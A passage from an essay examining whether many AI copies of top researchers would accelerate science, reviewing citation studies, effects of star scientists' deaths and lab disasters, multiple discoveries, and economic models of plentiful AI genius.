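Hiring twice as many physicists therefore produced about twice as many whose work others used, and hiring half as many would probably have lost half of them. The data also did not support Price's expectation that good scientists would increase more slowly than scientists as a whole. Cole and Meyer concluded that, contrary to the 1972 suggestion, the rate of advance did depend on how many people entered science.

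Their result could mean either that many able candidates were still looking for jobs or that hiring committees could not tell who would do well. If the first is right, a lack of jobs and money held back American physics in those years more than a lack of talent did, and adding brilliant AI researchers to a field like that would help less than adding posts and laboratories.

### What reference lists leave out

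In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected to using citations to measure influence, arguing that reference lists omit much of what influences a paper. A scientist who has learned from ten papers may cite only a later one that builds on them, which then gets the credit for all ten. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, although the physicist Ernst Mach and others had influenced him.

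Nintil replies that modern scientists cite much more thoroughly, and that adding the missing citations would probably make the distribution even more uneven. For example, biologists routinely copy DNA with a method called PCR, usually without citing the papers that introduced it. If they did, those already famous papers would have far more citations.

This reply works well for famous methods but poorly for people who never publish. A technician who works out why an experiment keeps failing may get a line of thanks at the end of the paper, or nothing, much as artisans did in earlier centuries. The MacRobertses' objection is strongest for experimental work, where this kind of help matters most.

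### A test on 870,000 papers

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the Coles' test on a far larger scale. They sorted nearly 870,000 papers published in 2003 by how many citations each later received. They then did the same for the papers these cited that had appeared since 1996.

In the life and health sciences, the top 1 percent of papers received more than a fifth of all references. Highly cited papers appear in many reference lists by definition, so this share alone doesn't test the Ortega hypothesis. Bornmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the most successful papers of 2003 cited top papers more often than less successful ones did. If the Ortega hypothesis is right, both groups should cite middling work equally often. If scientific advances are mostly a matter of chance, there should be no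 pattern.

The results favored the Newton hypothesis in all four broad fields studied. Papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more than the rest did, and cited middling papers less. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences, and smallest in the social sciences. Gaps in the data may explain some of this variation, because the database covered 43 percent of the references in life science papers but only 3 percent in social science papers.

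Authors might simply cite whatever is already famous, so Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002. People writing papers that appeared in 2003 could not yet know how many citations such recent work would receive. The repeated test showed almost the same pattern.

So authors were not just copying one another's reference lists. But they knew which laboratories and journals were prestigious, and this test can't remove that influence. A fashionable topic could also produce the pattern, because papers on it cite each other and all find many readers. Some of the citations may also be self-citations from large research programs. Bornmann and colleagues could not exclude these because too many authors share a name. For example, their database had 8,173 documents from 2009 by authors called Singh.

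They admit that technical support usually isn't cited, and that Ortega was writing about experimental science, which depends on it. They also note that top papers cite a fair amount of middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. They still suggest concentrating research money on scientists with highly cited papers, particularly in the life and health sciences. The citation evidence is strongest in those fields, but much of their laboratory work is done by people who aren't cited.

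The elite in these studies is much larger than a handful of geniuses. Nintil accepts the Newton hypothesis for citations and estimates the elite at perhaps 1 to 5 percent of scientists. Even 1 percent of the authors that Ioannidis and colleagues counted is about 150,000 people. Amodei's argument about biology depends on a stronger claim, that very few researchers make the discoveries behind most of the progress. The physicist Lee Smolin takes a similar view of the deepest problems in theoretical physics, where he counts perhaps two dozen visionaries worth supporting fully. Both could be right about those fields, but studies of the top few percent can't confirm it.

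### Careers that keep their rank

*Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025) followed 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years, and ranked each against others in the same discipline at three career stages. If success in science were mostly luck, leading scientists would often change places with others from one stage to the next.

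Of the scientists in the top tenth at mid-career, 52 percent had already been there early in their careers. Of those in the top tenth late in their careers, 54 percent had been there at mid-career. Both figures would be about 10 percent if the rankings were random at each stage. Only 0.5 percent of the top group at mid-career, and 1.4 percent late in their careers, had been in the bottom tenth one stage earlier. In most disciplines, having been in the top tenth earlier predicted being there later far better than team size, gender or international collaboration did.

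These rankings measure output, with extra weight for papers in prestigious journals, so they do not directly show who made important discoveries. Every coauthor also gets full credit for a paper, which favors people who run large groups. The study covers only people who stayed in science, while about half of scientists stop publishing within ten years. Those who left might have changed rank more often.

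Stable rankings are strong evidence against pure luck but much weaker evidence for talent, because cumulative advantage produces them too. The chemist who gets ahead early in Price's process usually stays ahead. Resources may also matter. In half of the disciplines Kwiek and Szymula studied, scientists at the 200 institutions with the most publications had roughly 30 to 50 percent higher odds of being in the top group late in their careers, after allowing for their earlier rank. The effect was largest in medicine, which Kwiek and Szymula suggest may reflect access to university hospitals and better training. But those institutions may also be good at choosing promising people.

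### How much is prestige

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name refers to a line in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have. If the effect is strong, citation counts measure fame as well as influence, and elite scientists look more important than they are.

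Prestige is hard to separate from quality because an award often brings money, which may lead to better research. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at papers that biologists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appointed them as investigators and funded them generously. They compared these papers with old papers by similar scientists who were not appointed. The appointment can't improve a paper already in print, so any extra citations should come from the scientist's new status.

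According to Nintil's summary of the results, papers published at least two years before the appointment gained no citations from it. Papers from the year just before it gained about three citations on average, and the gain shrank to about one after ten years. Younger scientists benefited more. Azoulay and colleagues argue that other researchers, unsure whether very recent work is sound, treat the appointment as a sign that experts have checked it. If so, even this small effect partly reflects useful information about the papers' quality.

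Nobel laureates are also cited far more than other scientists. The Coles found that in 1961, physicists who had won between 1957 and 1961 averaged 42 citations, those who would win in the next few years averaged 62, and other scientists averaged 5.5. The future winners didn't have the prize yet, so it can't have caused their citations. Jichao Li and colleagues found in 2020 that laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11 percent after the prize and later recovered. Many laureates had moved into new subjects, though the study doesn't show that this caused the fall.

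All these scientists were already well known, however, so the tests measure the effect of a little more fame on famous people. They are much weaker evidence of how much a famous supervisor helps a student. The Coles reported that 80 percent of American Nobel laureates had earned their doctorates at just nine universities. Those universities may have picked the most talented students, trained them better, or given them prestige and contacts that helped their careers, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

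Early success also brings money. A 2018 study by Bol and colleagues of a Dutch grant program for young scientists found that winners received about three times as much research funding over the eight years after the award as unsuccessful applicants, and were twice as likely to become full professors. Part of the gap came from unsuccessful applicants giving up on further applications. Winners also had better records to begin with, so the grant does not explain all of it. Nintil concludes that prestige has little effect overall, but the evidence supports this only for citations to finished papers, not for who gets the opportunity to do more research.

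### Whether somebody else would have done it

Even if citations credited every discovery fairly, they would not show how long other researchers would have taken to make it. Charles Darwin gets most of the credit for the theory of evolution by natural selection, but in 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the same idea. If Darwin had died in 1857, biologists would probably have heard of natural selection at about the same time, though with much less evidence for it.

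AI could speed up two discoveries by very different amounts even if they have the same number of citations. If several people are about to make a discovery, a thousand AI copies of the most famous of them might bring it forward by only a year or two. The copies could save decades if nobody else would have thought of it for that long.

The Coles accepted that other scientists would eventually duplicate any discovery, and argued only that the elite were harder to replace than the rest. Citation data can't settle that, because they don't show what would have happened without the elite. A better test is what happens to a field after scientists die unexpectedly or lose their posts.

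## What happens to science when star researchers are lost

Stars tend to work in growing fields, at rich universities and with able colleagues. If a star's collaborators publish a lot, the star may be helping them or may just have chosen good people to work with. A star's sudden death lets researchers distinguish the two explanations, because it removes the star without changing the field, the university or the colleagues.

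Output also changes for other reasons, such as age, so economists compare researchers who lost a star with similar researchers who did not. Suppose the collaborators of a star who died go from 10 papers a year to 8, while similar collaborators of a living star go from 10 to 9. The death then accounts only for the difference between 9 and 8, a loss of about 11 percent. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups' output would have changed in the same way if nobody had died. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable if their output changed in the same way before the death.

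### The collaborators of 112 stars

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or honors. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research and no older than 67. They had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of US medical schools. The study matched 96 percent of these coauthors with a scientist of similar age and output who had worked with a star who lived.

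After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent, with papers in often-cited journals counted more heavily. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover. As a check, the researchers gave the comparison group made-up dates of death and found no change in output after those dates.

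A five percent loss across 47 coauthors adds up to the work of more than two of them, in addition to everything the star would have written.

Losing a teammate does not fully explain the harm to the coauthors. On average, they had last published with the star nine years before the death, and close collaborators were affected only slightly more than occasional ones. Losing a patron does not seem to be the main cause either. Former students of the star did no worse than other coauthors, and neither did coauthors of stars who helped to award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

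The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 percent of their output, compared with 6.5 percent for the rest. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They could not rule out every kind of patronage, since a star might also have influenced journal editors on the coauthors' behalf.

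If that is right, it supports the fast forecasts in one respect, because a source of ideas that works as well from another city could presumably also work from a datacenter. But the study followed only people who had coauthored papers with a star, and other researchers may have gained from the star's death.

### The fields they left behind

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying the fields of 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About two fifths of the deaths were sudden, and the main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths.

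In the 2019 study, the researchers defined fields without relying on who cited or worked with whom. They took each paper the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used a search tool to find papers with similar keywords, titles and summaries. Each such set counted as one small field. For a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, the tool found 72 related papers. The researchers compared the 3,076 resulting fields with 31,142 fields built in the same way around papers by living stars.

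After a star died, collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the earlier papers, so in a field with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 papers to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The field's total output rose by an estimated 5.2 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts also exclude the star's own papers, so they make the change in the field's output look better than it was.

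The extra papers were unusually good, at least as measured by later citations.

| How often later papers cited the work | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | no clear change |
| Second quarter | no clear change |
| Third quarter | no clear change |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field before, though few were beginners. They worked on the field's central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere, adding new approaches without overturning the old ones. Papers that cited none of the field's earlier work became 14 percent more common, while papers that did cite it did not increase.

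It is less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent in the fields of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4 percent in the others, which was not statistically significant. The stars' collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. Among the most cited stars, there was no influx where many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These are only correlations, because fields with powerful insiders differ in other ways too.

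Another possibility is that the stars had run out of good ideas. Fields grew most where the star's work had been losing momentum. But most of the growth came in the fields of stars who died relatively young, so old age can't be the only explanation.

The newcomers did not publish more papers in total. They moved into the dead star's field and wrote less in others, and nobody knows whether the papers they gave up would have been worse, so the study does not show that science gains when a star dies. It does show that other able people were available and could produce highly cited work in the field soon after its leader died. An elite that receives most of a field's citations may hold that position partly because rivals chose to work on something else.

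### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Germany's history lets us compare the loss of researchers with the loss of laboratories, which we can't do by studying the deaths of star researchers alone. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people, some lost many buildings, and others lost little of either. Neither kind of loss depended on the quality of a department's research, so differences in later output should mostly reflect the losses.

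Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that when a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower. When a department lost 10 percent of its buildings, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. If output across departments follows a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists, and to about the 48th after losing the buildings.

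Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists. Waldinger's explanation is that stars attract other successful researchers. The University of Göttingen, for example, lost the physicists Max Born and James Franck and the mathematicians Emmy Noether and Richard Courant. A talented young physicist choosing a university in 1935 had much less reason to go there than one choosing in 1932.

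The fourfold difference between the effects of losing staff and losing buildings doesn't show where a university should spend its next million, because 10 percent of the staff and 10 percent of the buildings may not cost the same. Buildings were also easier to replace. West Germany rebuilt its universities after the war, but most of the scientists who had fled did not come back. If the government had not rebuilt, the damage from bombing might have lasted too.

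The results may also not apply today. In an article for the London School of Economics, Waldinger points out that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

### When a laboratory burns down

More recent disasters give some idea of how much equipment matters now. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any that hurt people. They compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere.

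The heads of damaged laboratories published 16 percent fewer papers on average, or 18 percent fewer when the count gave more weight to influential papers. Their best work suffered most, and twenty years later they still had not recovered. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage showed no such decline, which suggests that the cause was the lost equipment and not general disruption.

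Scientists who lost only things they could buy again, such as standard instruments, did worse for at most two years. The lasting harm came from losing things they had made themselves. In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed two cancer research laboratories. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

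This fits Waldinger's finding better than it seems to, because he measured departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A university can replace a bombed building and hire somebody with a working laboratory, so the department recovers even if the person who lost everything does not. The scientists who did recover by changing direction mainly had older laboratories, whose materials may have been tying them to a nearly exhausted subject. But they were also more senior and probably had better access to money and collaborators.

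The accidents also suggest that a star's output depends on more than what the star knows. These scientists survived with all of their knowledge and still permanently lost about a sixth of their output. An AI with the same knowledge would be in a similar position to the scientists in Santa Cruz just after the fire. It could order new microscopes, but it might need years to breed the strains again unless another laboratory shared them.

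### Scientists who change institutions

Deaths and disasters are rare, but scientists often change jobs, and these moves can help test whether a university makes its scientists productive or merely hires productive people. Scientists who move there should become more productive only if the university makes them so.

Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, applied this test to nearly 40,000 life scientists who moved. They measured output by papers in leading journals, weighted by citations, and attributed 50 to 60 percent of the gaps in average output between institutions to the institutions themselves. Someone who moves to a university where the average scientist produces 20 percent more can expect to produce about 10 to 12 percent more. The other 8 to 10 percentage points reflect the kind of people who work there.

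This result could be misleading if universities hire people who are already on the rise. The study's first version, *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025), found that in the ten years before a move, scientists heading for better places were not improving faster than those heading for worse ones. The two groups' output began to diverge about two years after the move. Universities might still spot promise that has not yet appeared in print. Editors may also be more willing to accept manuscripts from famous universities, which would make those places look more productive even if the research were the same.

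About two thirds of the effect of institutions is linked to their star researchers, whom Chandra and Xu define as the top 5 percent at each institution. On these figures, stars account for roughly a third to two fifths of the gap between institutions. This is weaker evidence of cause than the main result, because a university with excellent equipment and students would have more productive stars and more productive newcomers even if the stars helped nobody. Chandra and Xu say that the figure includes the laboratories and students that come with a star.

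The results are also hard to reconcile with those on the 112 deaths, where output fell no more among coauthors in the same institution than among those far away. If stars raise the output of people around them, their local coauthors should have lost the most. Universities may have compensated these coauthors, for example by giving them the star's laboratory space or hiring a replacement. Or the benefit of a good institution may come mostly from what surrounds its stars, which remains when one of them dies.

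Scientists do not seem to keep the advantage of a good institution when they leave. Chandra and Xu find that those who move to a worse institution lose about as much as those who move to a better one gain. The first version of their paper found larger gains than losses, so this result is less settled than the main estimate. If it holds, it counts against the view that a star mainly teaches others how to think, since people would take what they had learned with them.

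### One department's loss and the loss to science

A department can suffer badly from losing a star while science as a whole loses little. Born went on working in Edinburgh and Franck in Chicago. The young scientists who avoided Göttingen went elsewhere. Waldinger's figures measure the losses to departments, and some of the work they lost was done in other countries instead.

In 2014, the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured part of this transfer by comparing the research fields of Jewish chemists who fled from Germany to the United States with those of other German chemists. In the refugees' fields, patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent after 1933, and most of the increase came from people new to those fields. The refugees attracted newcomers, whereas the stars in the study of 452 deaths seem to have kept them away. One difference is that the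 refugees brought knowledge to a country that had less of it, while the American biologists had long dominated fields that everybody around them already knew.

In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied 9,483 elite life scientists and found that after a star moved, scientists at the old location cited the star's earlier papers almost as often as before. Citations in local patents did fall, which suggests that companies rely more than scientists do on having the person nearby.

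Moving a star can still change the total amount of science. Chandra and Xu's model multiplies a scientist's ability by the quality of the institution. Suppose two scientists have abilities of 3 and 1, and two institutions have qualities of 3 and 1. Putting the better scientist at the better institution gives 9 + 1 = 10 units of research, while the opposite arrangement gives 3 + 3 = 6. If the effects of ability and institution were added instead, both arrangements would give the same total. In their data, better scientists tend to work at better institutions, though far from always.

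None of these studies measures what science as a whole loses when a star dies. That would require knowing how science would have progressed if the star had lived. The comparison groups can't show this, because the star's death may affect them too. For example, newcomers to the dead star's field may have left a field in the comparison group.

### Discoveries made more than once

One way to estimate the loss is to look for more cases like Darwin and Wallace, where several people made the same discovery independently and losing one of them would only have delayed it.

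In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed. Robert Merton examined 264 such discoveries in 1961. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three people in 51, and nine people in two. Merton suspected that the true number was far higher, because scientists who learn they have been beaten often drop the project and leave no record of it.

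Merton argued that other scientists can replace everything a genius does, but that it takes many of them. He reported that 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin contained at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. It took 30 other scientists to make them, some of them great physicists themselves. A star could therefore be valuable even if no single discovery depended on one.

Lists like these are hard to interpret because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, 368 apples will have nobody reaching for them, 368 will have one person, 184 two, 61 three, and 19 four or more. There are three times as many pairs as triplets, close to Merton's ratio of 3.5. So Merton's list is what one would expect if scientists chose problems more or less by chance, and it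 does not prove that discoveries are inevitable once science is ready for them.

We can use the same model to estimate roughly how much losing people matters. If 1,000 pickers get 632 apples and 900 get 593, losing a tenth of the pickers reduces the harvest by 6 percent. The unpicked apples stay on the tree for somebody to find next year. But in this model everyone has the same reach. If some apples hang so high that only a few people can get to them, losing those people matters far more.

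Modern databases can reveal duplicate work that the historical lists missed. Scientists who determine a protein's structure deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, often before they publish and without knowing what rivals have deposited. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to find teams working on the same protein at the same time. The teams that came second were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish, and received 20 percent fewer citations. For such proteins, losing the winning team would have made little difference, since another had already done most of the work. But a lost team is easier to replace here than in many fields, because everyone can see which structures are missing.

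### How long the replacement takes

Discoveries that go unnoticed show how long science takes to make them again. Henry Cavendish left much of his work on electricity unpublished. In the early 1770s he established how electric force weakens with distance, a law Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. In 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published in 1827. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within a few months of each other.

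These delays of roughly 12, 46 and 34 years are not typical, because people remember the striking cases. Science also had far fewer workers then, so somebody would probably fill a gap faster today. But Mendel's case shows that a discovery can have several independent discoverers and still come decades later than it might have. Nobody else had made his discovery by 1870, even though any one of the three botanists could have dropped out in 1900 without much effect.

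Delays also add up when discoveries depend on one another. If ten results must follow in sequence and a star speeds up each by two years, the last one comes 20 years sooner. Losing a discoverer usually only delays a result, but such delays matter here because the forecasters disagree about timing.

CRISPR gene editing, Amodei's example of a discovery that came late, was also a multiple discovery. In 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that a CRISPR enzyme could be directed to cut chosen DNA, and a Lithuanian team led by Virginijus Šikšnys independently reached much the same result within months. If either team had been missing, biologists would have had the tool almost as soon. A better thinker might have found it years earlier, but both teams built on recent experiments, including a 2007 study showing that bacteria use CRISPR to resist viruses and a 2011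 study that identified a piece of RNA the enzyme needs.

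## Plentiful top researchers with limited experiments

Studies of lost stars measure the effect of having one fewer top researcher. AI could add thousands at once, because a company with a program as able as a star researcher could copy it. Copying the program wouldn't add microscopes or laboratory mice, so the value of the copies depends on what they could do with roughly today's supply of experiments.

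### Copying compared with hiring

An organization that wants more capable researchers normally has to search among more people, and the returns diminish quickly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. On an IQ scale, those are roughly 138 and 158, so searching a hundred times as many people gains about 20 points.

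Among 10,000 people, only about 60 are as able as the best of the 100. A company that had a program of that ability wouldn't need to search for more people like that, because it could run 10,000 copies of the program if it had enough computers.

The advantage is larger if researchers' output is very uneven, as Shockley found it to be. If each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies a researcher's output by 2.7, the best member of a team of 100 typically produces 12 times as much as the median member. A team of 100 copies of the best member would produce about seven times as much as the original team.

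This assumes that the copies do different things. If ten independent researchers each have a 10 percent chance of thinking of the right approach, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. Ten copies that reason identically will all have the same idea, so their chance stays at 10 percent.

Some of this is easy to fix. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a manager can give each copy different papers or a different problem. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked well together once they shared a map of the remaining work. A shared false belief is harder to remove, because no copy is likely to notice it. The agents in the aptamer project relied on the same sticky DNA shape and wasted most of a round of experiments.

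When experiments are scarce, the bell curve also limits how much copying researchers helps. Suppose a laboratory can run one experiment this month, and the value of the possible experiments follows a bell curve. The best of 100 proposals is 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better, but nobody knows in advance which one it is. If researchers' predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the results, choosing the most promising proposal gains only 0.75 standard deviations with 100 proposals and 1.2 with 10,000. If better judgment raised the correlation to 0.6, the gain with 100 proposals would double to 1.5, which is more than the laboratory would gain from 10,000 proposals at the original correlation.

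### Genius on demand

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents an economic model of how an organization would use an unlimited supply of genius. In the model, questions lie along a line of length 1, and people know the answer to only one, in the middle. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so a guess based on the known answer gets less reliable the farther a question is from the middle.

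Routine workers can only make such guesses. At a distance d from the known answer, their work is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance at which guessing becomes useless. Geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort reduces the value of their work to 1 − ηd². The same is true of AI geniuses, except that their coefficient, η_AI, may be higher than η. The table shows the value of each kind of work if q is 0.25, η is 2 and η_AI is 3.

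| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, so a manager uses them where they add most. With these numbers, they add most at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers become useless. They add less on the hardest questions, because those take so much effort.

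Once AI geniuses are plentiful, the manager moves human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest. Routine workers keep their old questions for a while because organizations change slowly. In the long run, AI replaces them completely if η_AI is no more than 1/q², which is 16 here. AI could therefore be eight times as costly as a human genius and still take over all the routine work.

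In the model, AI is never better than a human genius. A superintelligent researcher would have a lower η than any person, so human geniuses would have no advantage at any distance. The model also leaves out experiments. A genius gets an exact answer by mental effort alone, and the answer does not become public knowledge that others can build on. The model can therefore help predict who would do the thinking, but not how fast science would advance.

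### What becomes scarce

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025), a comment on that model, considers two things that might run short once AI geniuses are plentiful: computing power and problems that are ready for an AI to work on.

If there are more problems than computers can handle, computing power is scarce, and people keep their jobs because every problem they solve saves computing power. If there are more computers than problems and AI needs no human help, anyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. But if every problem still needs a human act, such as taking responsibility or doing something physical, human time is the bottleneck and all the income goes to workers.

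Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and within a year an AI had beaten radiologists on some tests. Demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record levels, because real cases vary more than test images and someone has to be liable for mistakes.

People can also create new problems for AI to solve, but they have to specify the job, supply the data and check the result, which Garicano calls a "packaging cost". Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80 percent of those it tries, so each attempt is worth 0.8 on average. If packaging costs 0.3 per problem, people will keep preparing problems until computing power runs short. If it costs 0.9, they will stop, and computers will stand idle.

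In science, this helps explain why mathematics sped up first. Mathematical problems are easy to package because a conjecture needs no laboratory data and a computer can check the proof. In drug development, checking the result can require a clinical trial. Superintelligent researchers could reduce the work of specifying a problem much more easily than the cost of a trial, so many biological questions might remain too expensive to hand over even if the thinking were free.

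### Answering questions and asking them

The case for copying assumes that AI will have the abilities that make star researchers valuable. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model-sharing company Hugging Face, doubted this in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He had been an excellent student because he could predict what examiners wanted, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned.

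Wolf thinks AI companies are building more students like him. The companies' hardest tests consist of questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to reject what every expert believed. Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than Amodei's country of geniuses. He agrees with Amodei that one or two great discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, so an AI that could do everything except make those discoveries would miss most of that progress.

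Wolf's historical examples are weaker than his argument. Einstein did fail his first entrance exam for university in Zurich, but he took it two years early and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also describes CRISPR as a known immune system that nobody thought to use for 25 years, but biologists only showed that it was an immune system in 2007, five years before the step to gene editing.

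Wolf underestimated AI in one respect. He wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but Robin has since connected an overlooked result about eye cells with a cause of blindness, and in 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis by combining ideas.

Wolf's main point holds up better. The Riemann hypothesis was a question from 1859, and a mathematician steered the search. Wolf had expected AI to produce great proofs soon and said in advance that he would not count them as revolutions. For him, a revolution would be like inventing the game of Go rather than finding a brilliant move in it.

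There is some evidence that AI can choose its own questions. The agents that experimented on a diamond rejected 75 proposals before accepting one, though people had built the apparatus, which determined what the agents could ask.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test closer to everyday research. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 percent.

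These were all moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would beat the researcher roughly 42 percent of the time. A model that does this is not simply obedient, but choosing a sensible next step is very different from doubting a textbook.

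If Wolf is right about obedience, copying makes the problem worse, because ten thousand copies of a model student may include none who distrust the accepted theory, as some of ten thousand people would. A manager could easily order some copies to attack every assumption in a field, but it would be hard to know which of the resulting doubts deserve an experiment, since most accepted theories are accepted for good reasons.

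### More papers and less progress

Even good ideas can do harm if there are too many to check. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that AI could slow progress while making individual scientists more productive. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but several studies find that breakthroughs have not kept pace. Universities reward scientists for publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to write may mostly add papers.

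Publishing more results could slow progress if a smaller share of them are sound. Suppose a laboratory has time to follow up 20 published results a year, and half of all results are sound. It then gains ten reliable findings a year. If AI multiplies the number of papers by ten but only a quarter of the results are now sound, the laboratory gains five, even though the world has five times as many sound results as before.

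Misuse of AI has already produced many unsound results. Narayanan and Kapoor have counted more than 600 papers, in about 30 fields, affected by errors in the use of machine learning. Often the training data included some of the test answers, which made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

The paradox is weaker evidence, because it began long before scientists used AI widely. Discoveries may have become harder to make, in which case the growth in papers did not cause the slowdown. AI can also help check work. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai.

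The argument applies best to scientists who use AI under today's incentives. A company running a million superintelligent researchers would have no reason to reward them for publishing. But it would still need to decide which of their claims to test, and testing false ones would still waste experiments.

### Experiments that run on computers

AI research is the best place to look for measurements, because companies already use AI heavily in it and its experiments are easy to count. Researchers train or change a model, then test how well it performs. These experiments use a lot of computing power, which is expensive and limited, though they need no animals or chemicals.

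Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that AI suddenly replaced each employee with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Together, the copies would do 900 times as much mental work, but computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as it had in recent years. The table gives the researchers' estimates, made in March 2024, of how many times as fast AI progress would be.

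| Researcher | A past project | AI progress overall | Experiments, if none had bugs | Experiments, if as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

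Forethought gives an overall range of 2 to 20. Over that range, each doubling of mental work makes progress only 7 to 36 percent faster. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run, and one pointed out that experiments already had to wait for computers.

They disagreed most about how much the copies could learn from small experiments. A small experiment needs little compute, so the main constraint is the time it takes to write the code, which AI would almost eliminate. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which greatly improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

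One researcher worried that the copies might "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code. Another thought an AI company could avoid the office politics and poor communication that slow down human companies.

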